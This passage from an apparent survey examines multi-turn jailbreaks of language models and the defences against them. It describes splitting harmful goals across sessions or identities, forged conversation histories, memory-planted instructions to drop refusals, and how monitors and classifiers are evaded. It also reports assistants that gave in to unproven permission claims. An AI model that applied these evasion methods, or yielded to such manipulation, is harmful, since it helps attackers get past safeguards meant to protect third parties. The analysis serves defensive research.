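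The effect varied by model. For GPT-4o, the rate was 5.5 per cent with five or six turns and 6.2 per cent with seven. For the Phi-3 models, it rose from 6.6 to 11.5 per cent even though they refused more often, because they refused early in the conversation but not later. *SAGE* suggests that the overall rate rose either because extra turns make an attack subtler or because they give it more chances. A turn limit would help in either case, but if extra turns just give an attack more chances, an attacker could get the same chances by starting a new conversation.

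A rate limit, which restricts how many messages a user can send in a given period, should mainly hinder attacks that need many tries. If a provider allows 50 messages a day, an attacker who needs nine messages per attack can still carry out five attacks a day, while someone who sends 1,000 variations of one prompt needs 20 days. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues offer indirect support. A smaller budget of exchanges and retries lowered ActorBreaker's success rate by 20 to 36 percentage points on four models but never changed Crescendo's by more than about 5. The evidence is only indirect because the budget did not limit the pace of messages.

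### Voice

A phone-style conversation puts time pressure on the attacker, who has a few seconds to work out how to adapt to a reply before the silence becomes awkward, though they can ask the assistant to wait.

Having to take turns is less of a problem for programs. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how long it took to prepare spoken attacks on ten open models. For the two kinds of reworded request with published timings, a language model rewrote the request in less than a third of the time the target needed to answer it. Turning the text into speech took longer, bringing the total preparation time to roughly one to two times the target's answering time. These were single-turn attacks, but the survey also describes a system that adapts Crescendo to speech, so gradual escalation doesn't depend on typing.

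A full-duplex voice model, which listens and speaks at the same time, may start to answer before the user has finished the request. *When Intent Arrives Late* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which the part of a request that reveals its purpose comes late. Across 3,136 sessions, the four models tested differed in when they began to respond.

A turn is less clearly a chance to refuse if the model starts answering too soon, because it has begun to help before the user has said what they want and would then have to stop partway through. Waiting longer would avoid this but slow the assistant for everyone. Xiao and colleagues measure responses to harmful and harmless requests together, because otherwise a model could look safer simply by responding less often.

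A similar problem can arise in typed chat when a product displays the reply as the model writes it. If an output monitor checks only the finished text, the user may have read most of it before the monitor acts.

In *DuplexJail*, Roh, Chandran and colleagues (2026) tested timing directly in speech. They played the same spoken input to four open full-duplex models at different moments and found that the timing changed how often the models gave harmful replies, though the effect differed between models. But interrupting a voice model within seconds is very different from leaving a text model waiting for an hour, so these results can't establish whether delays matter in typed chat.

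## Does forgetting between sessions stop these attacks?

A customer who fails to talk a shop's assistant into 40 per cent off a coffee machine can try again in a new chat the next day. If the assistant starts every session with an empty history, it has no record of the groundwork she laid or of its own refusals. Whether this helps her or the shop depends partly on whether the shop's monitor also starts each session without a history.

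### Four combinations of model and monitor

The model and the monitor can each start afresh or carry something over from earlier sessions.

| | Monitor checks each session alone | Monitor links sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Model starts afresh | The attacker has to rebuild any setting, but nothing connects the attempts | The attacker has to rebuild any setting, and the provider can connect the attempts |
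| Model carries context over | A setting planted once can affect later sessions, and the monitor can't trace where it came from | A planted setting can still affect later sessions, but the provider can trace it |

If neither carries anything over from one chat to the next, the customer can complain about a late delivery on Monday and a damaged box on Tuesday, then pose as a manager on Wednesday. Each chat contains one failed attempt, and the shop's only gain is that she has to start over each time.

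The attacker is worse off if the monitor links her sessions but the model does not. She loses her groundwork after each chat, while her failed attempts build up under her account. Her best hope is to make the sessions look like they come from three different customers.

The shop is most vulnerable when the model keeps context between sessions but the monitor doesn't. On Monday, the customer might get the assistant to save a note saying that she is a manager who can approve any discount. On Friday, she asks for 40 per cent off in one short message, and the software adds the note to the context. A monitor that checks only Friday's messages would miss the note that led the assistant to agree.

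If both carry information over, the note still works on Friday, but the shop can trace it to Monday's chat, delete it and look for other requests it affected. However, the shop has to store more about its customers than in any other case.

A chat product with persistent memory belongs in the bottom row, unless the user opens a temporary chat. A user will have a harder time finding out which column it belongs in, because a provider that keeps logs doesn't necessarily use them to link sessions.

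### What the attacker loses

An attack that builds on the model's own earlier text can't simply continue in a new session. If the customer asks the assistant to add her name to "that message", the new session won't contain the message she means.

Some attacks depend less on their history. The one that Li, Zhang and colleagues tested was weaker without it but would still have reached about two-thirds of its goals.

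The attacker can also rebuild the missing context. In the previous section's eight-step calculation, returning to the first step after every stop added only a few messages against a lenient model, but made the attack about five times as long against a stricter one. Starting afresh is therefore a serious obstacle only if the model already refuses often and the attacker can't continue in the old session.

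Rebuilding the setting in a new session may take much less effort than the original attack. Ha and colleagues found that many successful conversations still work when condensed into one message, so an attacker who has saved one might restore the setting at once.

A short context window can have a similar effect within a long session. When the software drops the oldest turns, it may remove the attacker's groundwork, but it may also remove an early refusal. If the software writes a summary instead, the result depends on what the summary keeps. The coffee customer would benefit from "The customer trains new staff" but not from "the customer has asked for a forbidden discount twice".

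### What the attacker gains

An attacker can keep notes between sessions even if the model forgets. Rayhan and Jahan (2026) report in *Transient Turn Injection* that an attacker who keeps track of earlier replies can sometimes get unsafe answers from a model that doesn't remember them, though they tested only 50 prompts on each of 13 older models.

A new session also removes earlier refusals from the context, so it can partly substitute for backtracking, even in a product that doesn't let users edit a conversation. It removes the helpful replies too, so it suits an attacker who has made little progress.

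The attacker can also split the goal so that no session contains all of it. If the goal is $T$ and the pieces are $c_1$ to $c_n$, then

$$c_1 \cup c_2 \cup \dots \cup c_n = T$$

Each session supplies one piece, and the attacker puts them together elsewhere, as the customer did with her three questions about discount codes.

#### Measuring the effect of splitting

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested this on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They built an agent, a model with tools for tasks such as searching the web, sending email and saving files. The two harmful goals were to produce a phishing kit, used to trick people into giving up their passwords, and to make a Molotov cocktail.

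An expert divided each goal into pieces. Isak and Dressman sent the pieces all in one message, one after another in a single conversation, or each in a new session. A new session received an earlier session's output only if its piece required it, and never received the earlier conversation.

With 20 runs for each combination of model and goal, there were 360 runs per method. On average, keeping the sessions separate helped the attacker. The attack succeeded in 37.4 per cent of runs with separate sessions, compared with 26 per cent with several turns and 18.7 per cent with one message.

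Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the pieces were in separate sessions. This fits the explanation that a model is less likely to refuse when its context doesn't show how the pieces combine.

Splitting the task across sessions made no meaningful difference on two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. The test also covered only two goals, which is a small sample. Each session could continue until its piece was finished, so an attacker who split the task may have had more tries than one who sent a single message.

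A run counted as a success if a judge model found that the combined output met at least half the items on a checklist, so the figures don't give the share of runs that produced a complete phishing kit or weapon.

They also don't measure how much the attacker gained compared with working alone. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) addresses this with an attacker who has a weak model without safeguards and wants help from a stronger one. The weak model splits the task and combines the stronger model's answers. The paper argues that a meaningful test needs tasks the weak model can't complete by itself. Making a Molotov cocktail is a doubtful choice by that standard, since people did it long before chatbots existed.

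### How much does a monitor have to check?

Li and colleagues argue that how much a monitor needs to see depends on how the attacker organises the harmful intent. In their account, a single message is enough to detect a blunt request, but detecting gradual escalation takes the whole session, and detecting a goal split across sessions takes several linked sessions. Their abstract says that they "show" this widening from turn to session to linked sessions, but they argued the part about linked sessions without experiments. The argument is still hard to fault, because a monitor can't detect a pattern in material it doesn't have. A wider scope need not slow the response either. Li and colleagues suggest that a monitor could update its risk estimate as each linked turn arrives, and ask for a review once the estimate passes a threshold.

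*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* made a similar case in 2025, using the example of someone seeking a remote job under a false identity. A single request for help could come from any job applicant, so the provider has to compare requests from separate conversations to detect the fraud.

Linking conversations seems to help. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested a monitor that groups related earlier conversations, using simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. It detected attacks more often and earlier than a monitor that checked each conversation alone, and it disrupted fewer harmless conversations. The paper concludes that this kind of monitoring "helps to catch but does not solve distributed cyber misuse".

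#### When the provider can't link the sessions

Isak and Dressman propose a monitor that connects sessions through the user's account, and assume that the attacker uses only one account. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who uses several identities that the provider can't connect.

The discount codes can illustrate their central argument. Suppose one account asks how the shop's codes are built, another asks which letters stand for a branch, and a third asks how a code shows the percentage. One person may control all three accounts and combine the answers, or the accounts may belong to three curious customers who never meet. The shop's records are identical in both cases. Any rule that relies only on those records must treat both cases the same way, so it either lets the attacker through or blocks innocent customers.

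Sun and colleagues show that this problem remains even if the monitor can determine exactly what each answer would contribute to a harmful task, because it still can't identify who will combine the answers.

The provider has some chance of spotting the attack if ordinary users behave differently from the attacker. If most people who ask such questions have long-standing accounts, a question from a new account stands out. The provider loses this advantage if ordinary users also arrive through new accounts. It also loses it if the attacker can retry, because the attacker learns about what gets through each time a request is allowed or blocked.

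Sun and colleagues tested the theory on 91 tasks that models refuse when someone asks for them directly. They also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. A defence could block at most 1 per cent of these and 0.5 per cent of unrelated traffic. If one in ten ordinary requests asked for such a piece, the total share it could block would be

$$0.1 \times 1\% + 0.9 \times 0.5\% = 0.55\%$$

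That is 5,500 wrongly blocked requests in every million, so the limits are not especially strict.

All ten defences either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. On kinds of task the defences had not encountered before, the attacks succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time at the first attempt and every time by the second. An attacker who learned from the decisions succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time, compared with 47.2 per cent for one who kept to a fixed approach.

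These rates describe a capable attacker under favourable conditions. In the main measure, an attack succeeded if the defence let through every request the attacker needed, whether or not the combined answers worked. The attacker also had a ready supply of new identities, which may be expensive in practice if a provider asks for a phone number or payment. Sun and colleagues list possible remedies, including reliably linking identities and imposing a cost on new ones. They acknowledge that stronger identity checks reduce privacy and access, for example for people with good reasons not to give their names.

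### What did real attackers do?

Researchers designed all the attacks above. On 4 August 2026, Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published evidence from real attacks. It collected prompt logs, records of what people asked AI tools to do, from computers attackers had used. The tools included Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so the evidence is mostly about coding assistants, not ordinary chat.

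Talos describes how common each tactic was without giving numbers. It calls its collection "significant" but doesn't say how many logs or attackers it includes. Claims to own the target system were among the most common tactics, and the models often accepted them without proof. Talos also found many cases of people describing their work as a security competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays people to report flaws. It says splitting risky work across sessions and files was effective but doesn't say how often attackers did it.

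*Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026), a news report on Talos's analysis, highlights splitting in its headline, but Talos gives at least as much weight to people simply saying they had permission.

In one case, an assistant warned an operator that a plan to email millions of people resembled phishing. The operator claimed the recipients had once used the operator's website. The assistant accepted this and withdrew its objection, even though the dataset names suggested the addresses came from other companies.

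The clearest case of splitting was Hephaestus, a set of hacking tools that divided each automated operation among more than a dozen specialised agents. None of the agents had the full objective, and Talos found little or no evidence of refusals. The effect resembles splitting the work between chat sessions, since each model received only a fragment.

Talos concludes that safeguards gave little protection, but its cases are more mixed. Several models asked for proof of permission before they would test a company's systems. Another model repeatedly objected to helping someone who appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but only after it had supplied the basic attack software. One attacker met so much resistance that they switched to a model without safeguards, so the refusals didn't protect the attacker's targets.

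The sample may also be unrepresentative, because it covers attackers who left their logs where Talos could find them, and they were probably more careless than most. Talos couldn't always tell criminals from legitimate security researchers. Its findings are good evidence that attackers split tasks and sometimes benefit from it, but they can't show how often either happens.

Checking sessions separately also makes false claims of permission harder to catch. An attacker can claim to own one company's server today and another's tomorrow, and each claim may look plausible on its own. A monitor that linked the sessions could flag an account that claimed to own dozens of unrelated systems.

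### Can the provider trust the conversation history?

Forgetting between sessions offers little protection if the user can supply a false conversation history, as many APIs allow. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) describes this as a weakness in the design of the whole system. Of the 20 models tested with false histories, only two, both versions of Llama 2, resisted every task in the published results, which allowed up to five attempts per task. All the models date from early 2025 or before. Microsoft says that products that keep the conversation on their own servers, such as ChatGPT and its own Copilot, are not vulnerable to this method.

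It suggests two remedies for providers of programming interfaces. One is to store a limited amount of conversation history on the server, so that the developer can't rewrite it. The other is to sign the history. The provider uses a secret key to calculate a code from the text, then checks the code when the developer sends the text back. If the developer changed "spinach" to "chard" in the gardening conversation, the code would no longer match and the provider could reject the request.

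A provider can't tell from a signature whether the caller has left out the end of a conversation. After a refusal, an attacker could resend only the earlier part with its original, valid signature. A provider that kept its own record could notice that the conversation had continued past that point to a refusal.

Neither remedy stops gradual escalation, because the model did write the earlier replies. Strict checks would also inconvenience developers who have good reasons to shorten long conversations or add sample replies. They offer little help with open-weight models, since people who run a model on their own computers control everything it receives.

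### Does persistent memory help the attacker or the defender?

Persistent memory can save an attacker from having to rebuild the jailbreak in each session. One fraud operator in the Talos logs saved instructions telling the assistant to act without ethical refusals and to treat every target as approved in advance. The software then supplied these instructions automatically in later sessions. Talos considers this more durable than persuading the model each time, but doesn't report how much the saved instructions raised the success rate.

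Someone other than the user can plant a memory, in which case the user is the victim. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that hostile material in one session can affect what an assistant stores and how it behaves later, even after that material is gone.

Memory can also weaken safeguards without an attacker. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studied office assistants that handled many separate tasks, some in a simulated medical practice and university office. Unsafe behaviour increased as ordinary memories accumulated. One proposed explanation is that routine work made handling information close to passwords seem normal, while the growing number of memories made the cues to hide it less prominent.

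*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how 18 models used stored information about a user. The median failure rate was 53 per cent when a model should have kept a memory out of an unrelated conversation, and 97 per cent when memories could lead the model to reinforce the user's biases. The benchmark doesn't measure how often these failures happen in everyday use, and neither kind is a jailbreak. Still, the results suggest that models give stored statements too much weight, which would help an attacker who had planted a false one.

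The same memory could help a defender. If the shop's assistant saved a note that it had refused the customer a 40 per cent discount, the note would carry over into her next chat. Like a refusal in the conversation history, it might make later refusals more likely, though Jordan's results suggest that it could sometimes have the opposite effect. Isak and Dressman left memory systems out of their experiment, so it can't show whether such a note would help.

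A more basic problem is that users can often delete the memories a chatbot has saved about them or open a chat that doesn't use them, so a warning stored there would catch only attackers who did neither. The provider's own safety records are more reliable because users can't edit them.

Memories that shape an assistant's replies and records kept for monitoring need different rules. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that assistants store as little as possible by default and that people be able to review and revoke what is stored. That makes sense for the memories, because it limits planted instructions and leaks of private information. A monitor needs records that an attacker can't revoke, and it has to keep them for innocent users too, since the provider doesn't know in advance who is splitting a task.

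A provider could keep the two stores separate, with a small memory that the user controls and a restricted safety log that the provider deletes after a fixed period. The length of that period would still be a compromise, because a 30-day log can't connect two sessions two months apart, and a one-year log would hold far more of other people's questions about their health, money and families.

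## Which defences follow a conversation, and what do they cost?

A monitor that checks one message at a time can miss an attack that builds up slowly. Suppose the shop's monitor gives each turn a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks any turn that scores more than 0.5. The customer who wants 40 per cent off a coffee machine spreads her request over five turns, which score 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.4 and 0.45. The monitor blocks none of them, so she gets the discount. One remedy is to add up the risk across the conversation.

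The shop could keep a running score instead:

$$S_t = r_t + 0.8 S_{t-1}$$

Here $r_t$ is the risk of turn $t$, and $S_t$ is the running score after it. Each turn adds its risk to 80 per cent of the previous score, so older turns gradually count for less. The monitor blocks the conversation when the score passes 1.0.

A second customer asks about refunds, warranties and seasonal offers. He wants nothing forbidden, but he mentions prices so often that each of his turns scores 0.25.

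| Turn | Attacker's risk | Attacker's running score | Second customer's risk | Second customer's running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.23 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 6 | | | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 7 | | | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 8 | | | 0.25 | 1.04 |

The running score stops the attack at the fifth turn. It also blocks the second customer at the eighth turn, although none of his messages was as risky as the attacker's second message.

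Raising the limit to 1.25 would spare him however long he talked, because his score never quite reaches that figure, but the attacker would also get through with 1.23. The shop could instead carry forward 50 per cent rather than 80 and set the limit at 0.7. That would separate the two, since the attacker reaches 0.79 and he never gets above 0.5. However, a monitor with a shorter memory is worse at detecting slower attacks, so the best setting depends on the shop's future conversations.

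### Learning what to remember

A monitor can learn from examples how much to carry forward from earlier turns. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) replace the single running score with a state of 2,048 numbers. They work at Highflame, a company building a wider security system around this monitor.

A small language model first turns each user message into a list of numbers. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, then uses this list to update the state:

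$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

$h_t$ is the state after turn $t$, and $\tilde{h}_t$ is a proposed new state, which the network calculates from the latest message and the old state. The values in $z_t$ set how much of each old number to replace, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. Unlike the shop, which always carried forward 80 per cent, the network varies this share with the conversation. A final classifier receives both the state and the latest message, so it can still flag a blunt request at the first turn.

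Albrethsen and colleagues trained the system on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious. They tested it and nine other monitors on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. The table shows six of the ten monitors. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that were attacks.

| Monitor | Attacks detected | Precision | Average turn of detection | Delay per turn |
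|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 86% | 4.24 | 19 ms |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 76% | 5.83 | 4 ms |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 57% | 83% | 5.03 | 125 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42% | 65% | 6.09 | 43 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 36% | 84% | 3.12 | 64 ms |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 11% | 62% | 8.00 | 77 ms |

These figures imply that DeepContext wrongly flagged about 28 of the 800 harmless conversations, or 3.5 per cent. False alarms at that rate would be a bigger problem if attacks were rarer than in this test, where they made up one conversation in five. If one in 1,000 were an attack, the monitor would catch 83 attacks in 100,000 conversations and wrongly flag about 3,500 harmless chats. Only one flag in 43 would be right, so a provider would do better to send flagged conversations for a second check than to block them.

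The test may also overstate the monitor's accuracy. The attacks had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations only four, so the network could have gained some of its accuracy by using length as a sign of an attack. Early detection is also hard to judge. Qwen3Guard has the lowest average detection turn in the table, but Albrethsen and colleagues suspect that it mostly catches obvious attacks. DeepContext's average of 4.24 turns doesn't show how often it detected an attack before the model gave a harmful answer.

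All the test conversations came from existing collections, so no attacker could adapt to the monitor. The delay of 19 milliseconds is too short for a user to notice, but it rises to 474 milliseconds on a computer without a graphics processor. The comparison with slower monitors is less reliable, because the paper gives Granite Guardian's delay as 125 milliseconds in one place and 1,430 milliseconds in another.

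DeepContext covers one session. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that companies could audit its stored states instead of keeping and reading large text logs. That might expose less of what users wrote, but the states could still reveal something about those users, and a reviewer couldn't read the states to check whether a flag was fair.

### When more history makes detection worse

Albrethsen and colleagues tested four large safety models, giving each either the whole conversation at every turn or only the last five turns. None did better with the whole conversation, perhaps because harmless talk dilutes the signs of an attack. Llama Guard 4's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with precision and has a maximum of 1, was 0.42 with the whole conversation and 0.51 with the last five turns.

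A detector of a very different kind has a similar problem. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested GradSafe, an earlier method designed for single prompts. GradSafe pairs a prompt with the answer "Sure" and calculates the gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that answer more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions, so the method compares each new gradient with a typical harmful one:

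$$\text{score}(x) = \cos(\nabla L(x, \text{“Sure”}),\, g_{\text{unsafe}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\nabla L$ is its gradient over a small set of safety-related parameters, and $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the typical harmful direction. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

Sheta and colleagues applied this score to each user message alone, to groups of neighbouring messages and to all the user's messages together. For groups, they took the highest group score as the conversation's overall score. The attacks were the 537 human jailbreaks in MHJ, and the model was Llama 3.1 8B. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

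With groups of three messages, the AUC was 0.98 when the harmless conversations were 183 polished examples written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fell to 0.76 when the researchers instead used 2,000 real conversations, matched to the attacks in length, from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. A threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7 per cent of the artificial conversations flagged 90.9 per cent of the real ones. WildChat includes some jailbreak attempts, so a few of those flags may be correct, but the rate is still far too high for the monitor to be useful.

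The table shows the AUC against WildChat for different attacks, models and amounts of history.

| Attacks and model | One message | Three messages | All user messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Human attacks, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

In human attacks on Llama, the detector can still find some of the harmful signal, but it works best when it scores each message separately, ignoring how the messages connect. With false alarms on 10 per cent of harmless conversations, this catches 51 per cent of the attacks, compared with 32 per cent when it scores all the messages together. On Qwen, scoring them together works better, but all the results are close to guessing, so scoring fewer messages at a time isn't a general remedy.

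With more than one message, successful Crescendo attacks usually score *lower* than ordinary chats. Sheta and colleagues point out that the detector receives only the user's side of the conversation. In a Crescendo attack, that side can be polite and neutral while the harmful material appears in the model's replies. Reversing the score wouldn't help, because the detector would then misrank the human attacks on Llama.

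Using the method live requires access to the model's parameters and an extra calculation for each user message. Sheta and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the detector, but Crescendo defeated it even without such adaptation.

### Checking a reply in its conversation

A monitor that also checks replies has a better chance against such attacks. Anthropic's first widely publicised system of this kind did not give its output check the context it needed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Language models generated training examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The output classifier updates its score as the model writes and can cut a reply off partway through.

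The paper's main results come from two versions of the system. People in a bug-bounty programme spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get the first version, a prototype, to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused many more requests than later versions did.

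The second version was practical enough for live use. It raised refusals on Claude's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent. The evidence for its strength came from automated tests, in which the guarded model refused more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without the classifiers. The 3,000 hours of human attacks therefore provide little direct evidence of this version's strength.

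Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, later found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a request through a larger text, or have the model word its answer so that it made little sense without the question. However, two attacks of this general kind also reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test, from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other.

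The new system checks each part of a reply together with the conversation that led to it, so its observation scope is the session. To limit the computation this requires, Cunningham and colleagues use two stages. A probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal numbers, scores every reply as the model writes it. If the score passes a limit, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. During a month of live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage.

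The probe has to score the conversation before the reply is complete. This makes training harder because two conversations can open with the same harmless words and only one turn harmful later. Ordinary training would teach the probe to rate the shared opening as 50 per cent likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and give the most weight to the places where those scores are highest. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless and raise its score only when the harm appears.

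They had human attackers try to get four systems to answer eight questions about the same kinds of weapons. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got answers to at least six of the eight, in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The computing cost is relative to the first row.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Live queries refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
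| Separate input and output checks | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Reply checked in its conversation | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| The same, in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The new system uses much less compute, but it reduces refusals by less than the paper's headline suggests. The headline compares a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent, so the reduction from that version is about a third. The new system's accuracy also varies between users, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

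The last row gives weak evidence that the final system is the strongest. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and if they occurred independently, the chance of one or none would be about 12 per cent. The last three rows combined give better evidence for checking replies in context, with eight serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate. But the guarded models, questions and rewards also changed between tests.

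This defence faced the most determined adaptive attackers of any in this section. The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and could change their approach whenever it blocked them. They found no universal jailbreak, defined here as one that gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage system without a probe either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Failure to find a universal jailbreak in a bounty programme therefore doesn't prove that none exists.

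The classifiers tested here cover only this small group of weapons. Anthropic would have to train others to block a phishing kit or a forbidden discount, and each new subject would add wrongful refusals.

### Misleading the attacker's judge

Automated attacks often depend on a second model, called a judge, to score how close the attack has come to its goal after each reply. The attacking program uses this score to decide whether to reword its last message, move on or stop.

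*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence meant to make that score misleading. It rewrites every reply before the user receives it, keeping the meaning but using wording that leads a judge model to rate a harmless reply as more harmful. The program may then build on a useless reply as if it were progress, or stop because the score has reached its maximum.

Gong and colleagues trained the rewriter, a language model with four billion parameters, on pairs of replies that had the same meaning but received different scores from Llama Guard. A separate model checks that the original and the rewrite each imply the other. If a rewrite fails this check, the system tries again, up to five times.

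They ran five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o with 159 harmful goals from HarmBench. They judged success by the original replies, so the rewriting couldn't lower the success rate just by misleading their judge. The table shows the share of goals reached.

| Defence | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 73.0% | 58.3% |
| Temporal Context Awareness | 76.1% | 67.7% | 54.2% |
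| Neural Barrier Function | 75.5% | 64.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.7% | 58.0% | 40.4% |
| D-Judge | 12.0% | 17.0% | 8.6% |

Temporal Context Awareness and Neural Barrier Function both track risk across turns, but they helped less than Qwen3Guard, which checked each turn separately. Tracking the conversation evidently gives no advantage if the detector is poor at recognising harm. D-Judge, which does not try to recognise attacks, did far better than all three.

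Gong and colleagues also tested attackers that partly adapted to the defence. Warning the attacker's judge that replies might be reworded made almost no difference, and X-Teaming still reached only 17.0 per cent of its goals. When X-Teaming kept going after a maximum score, the rate rose to 30.8 per cent, so part of the protection had come from attacks stopping too soon. The choice of judge also mattered. With GPT-5.4 as the judge and a different scoring scale, D-Judge lowered X-Teaming's success rate from 65.2 to 34.8 per cent.

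The defence does little against an attacker who doesn't use a judge model. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that it probably won't stop attacks prepared in advance on another model. It may not do much against people either, because they can read the replies and tell for themselves whether the attack is working. All the attacks in the test were automated.

The defence delays replies for every user. The rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and averages 1.5 attempts in ordinary use, so a 500-token reply would arrive about four seconds later. The check on meaning also requires a complete reply, which would make it hard to display the words as the model writes them.

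D-Judge lowers the quality of replies somewhat. On MT-Bench, a general conversation test that a model scores out of ten, the average fell from 8.99 to 8.34, and the writing score fell from 9.65 to 8.25. The real loss may be smaller, because the rewriter is designed to mislead models that score replies. Scores on a test of following precise instructions showed almost no change. D-Judge works on one reply at a time, so it doesn't need to store anything about the user and has little effect on privacy.

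### Training the model on conversations

Developers can also train the model itself to refuse when a harmful request comes late in a conversation. Albrethsen and colleagues mention one such method, MTSA, which uses reinforcement learning to reward safe behaviour during multi-turn attacks, but they did not test it.

This defence needs no separate monitor or extra records, and it adds no delay in live use. It can draw only on the current session, excluding any turns the user has removed. The main risk is that the model would learn to refuse harmless requests just because the conversation is long. When attackers find a new method, the developer may have to retrain the model, which takes longer than updating a monitor.

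The evidence that such training works is indirect. In Cisco's tests of bare models, multi-turn attack success rates ranged from about 8 to 88 per cent. Differences between the models clearly matter, but the study can't show how much of the range is due to multi-turn examples in training. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same harmful requests, presented alone to one copy and at the end of long conversations to the other. Adaptive attackers would then try to break both copies, and ordinary users would hold long, harmless conversations with each to check how often it wrongly refuses.

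### Acting on the account

None of these defences can detect a goal split across several sessions. Account-level monitoring adds up warnings from all of a user's sessions. The provider can then limit the user's messages, demand more proof of identity or close the account. OpenAI lists a conversation monitor, "actor level enforcement" and trust-based access among the safeguards for GPT-5.5, released in 2026.

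Direct measurements of how much bans and message limits slow attackers are hard to find, but the bounty results allow a rough estimate. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final system in 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour. The one serious jailbreak took 30 hours to find, or about 3,400 messages at that pace. With a limit of 50 messages a day, that would take about 68 days on one account, or about a week on ten.

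Bans could hinder the attacker more. If the classifier blocked half of the 3,400 messages and the provider closed each account after ten blocks, the attacker would use up 170 accounts. As in the eight-step calculation, a stop matters much more if the attacker can't just retry. An adaptive attacker would spread the work over several identities, so the protection depends on how expensive those identities are and how easily the provider can link them.

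Counting blocks also punishes innocent people who use a system heavily. Someone who sends 50 messages a day sends 18,250 a year. If the classifier wrongly refused 0.05 per cent of them, that person would get about nine blocks a year, and a biologist might get more. A lifetime limit of ten would eventually close the account, which does more harm than a wrongful refusal because the user loses all access. The provider could make old blocks count for less over time, as in the running score, or have a person review the account before closing it.

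These defences also affect privacy differently. A message limit requires only a count of messages, so the provider doesn't need to read them. Adding up warnings requires a record of each user's warnings, and anyone who reviews a ban will probably need the conversations as well.

### How long does it take an expert to break in?

Since no defence stops every attack, one way to compare them is to measure the attacker's effort. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done this for models from leading developers. According to its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, which it defines as an attack that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested.

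An expert took ten minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse on one model. The same task took more than seven hours on another model released six months later. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

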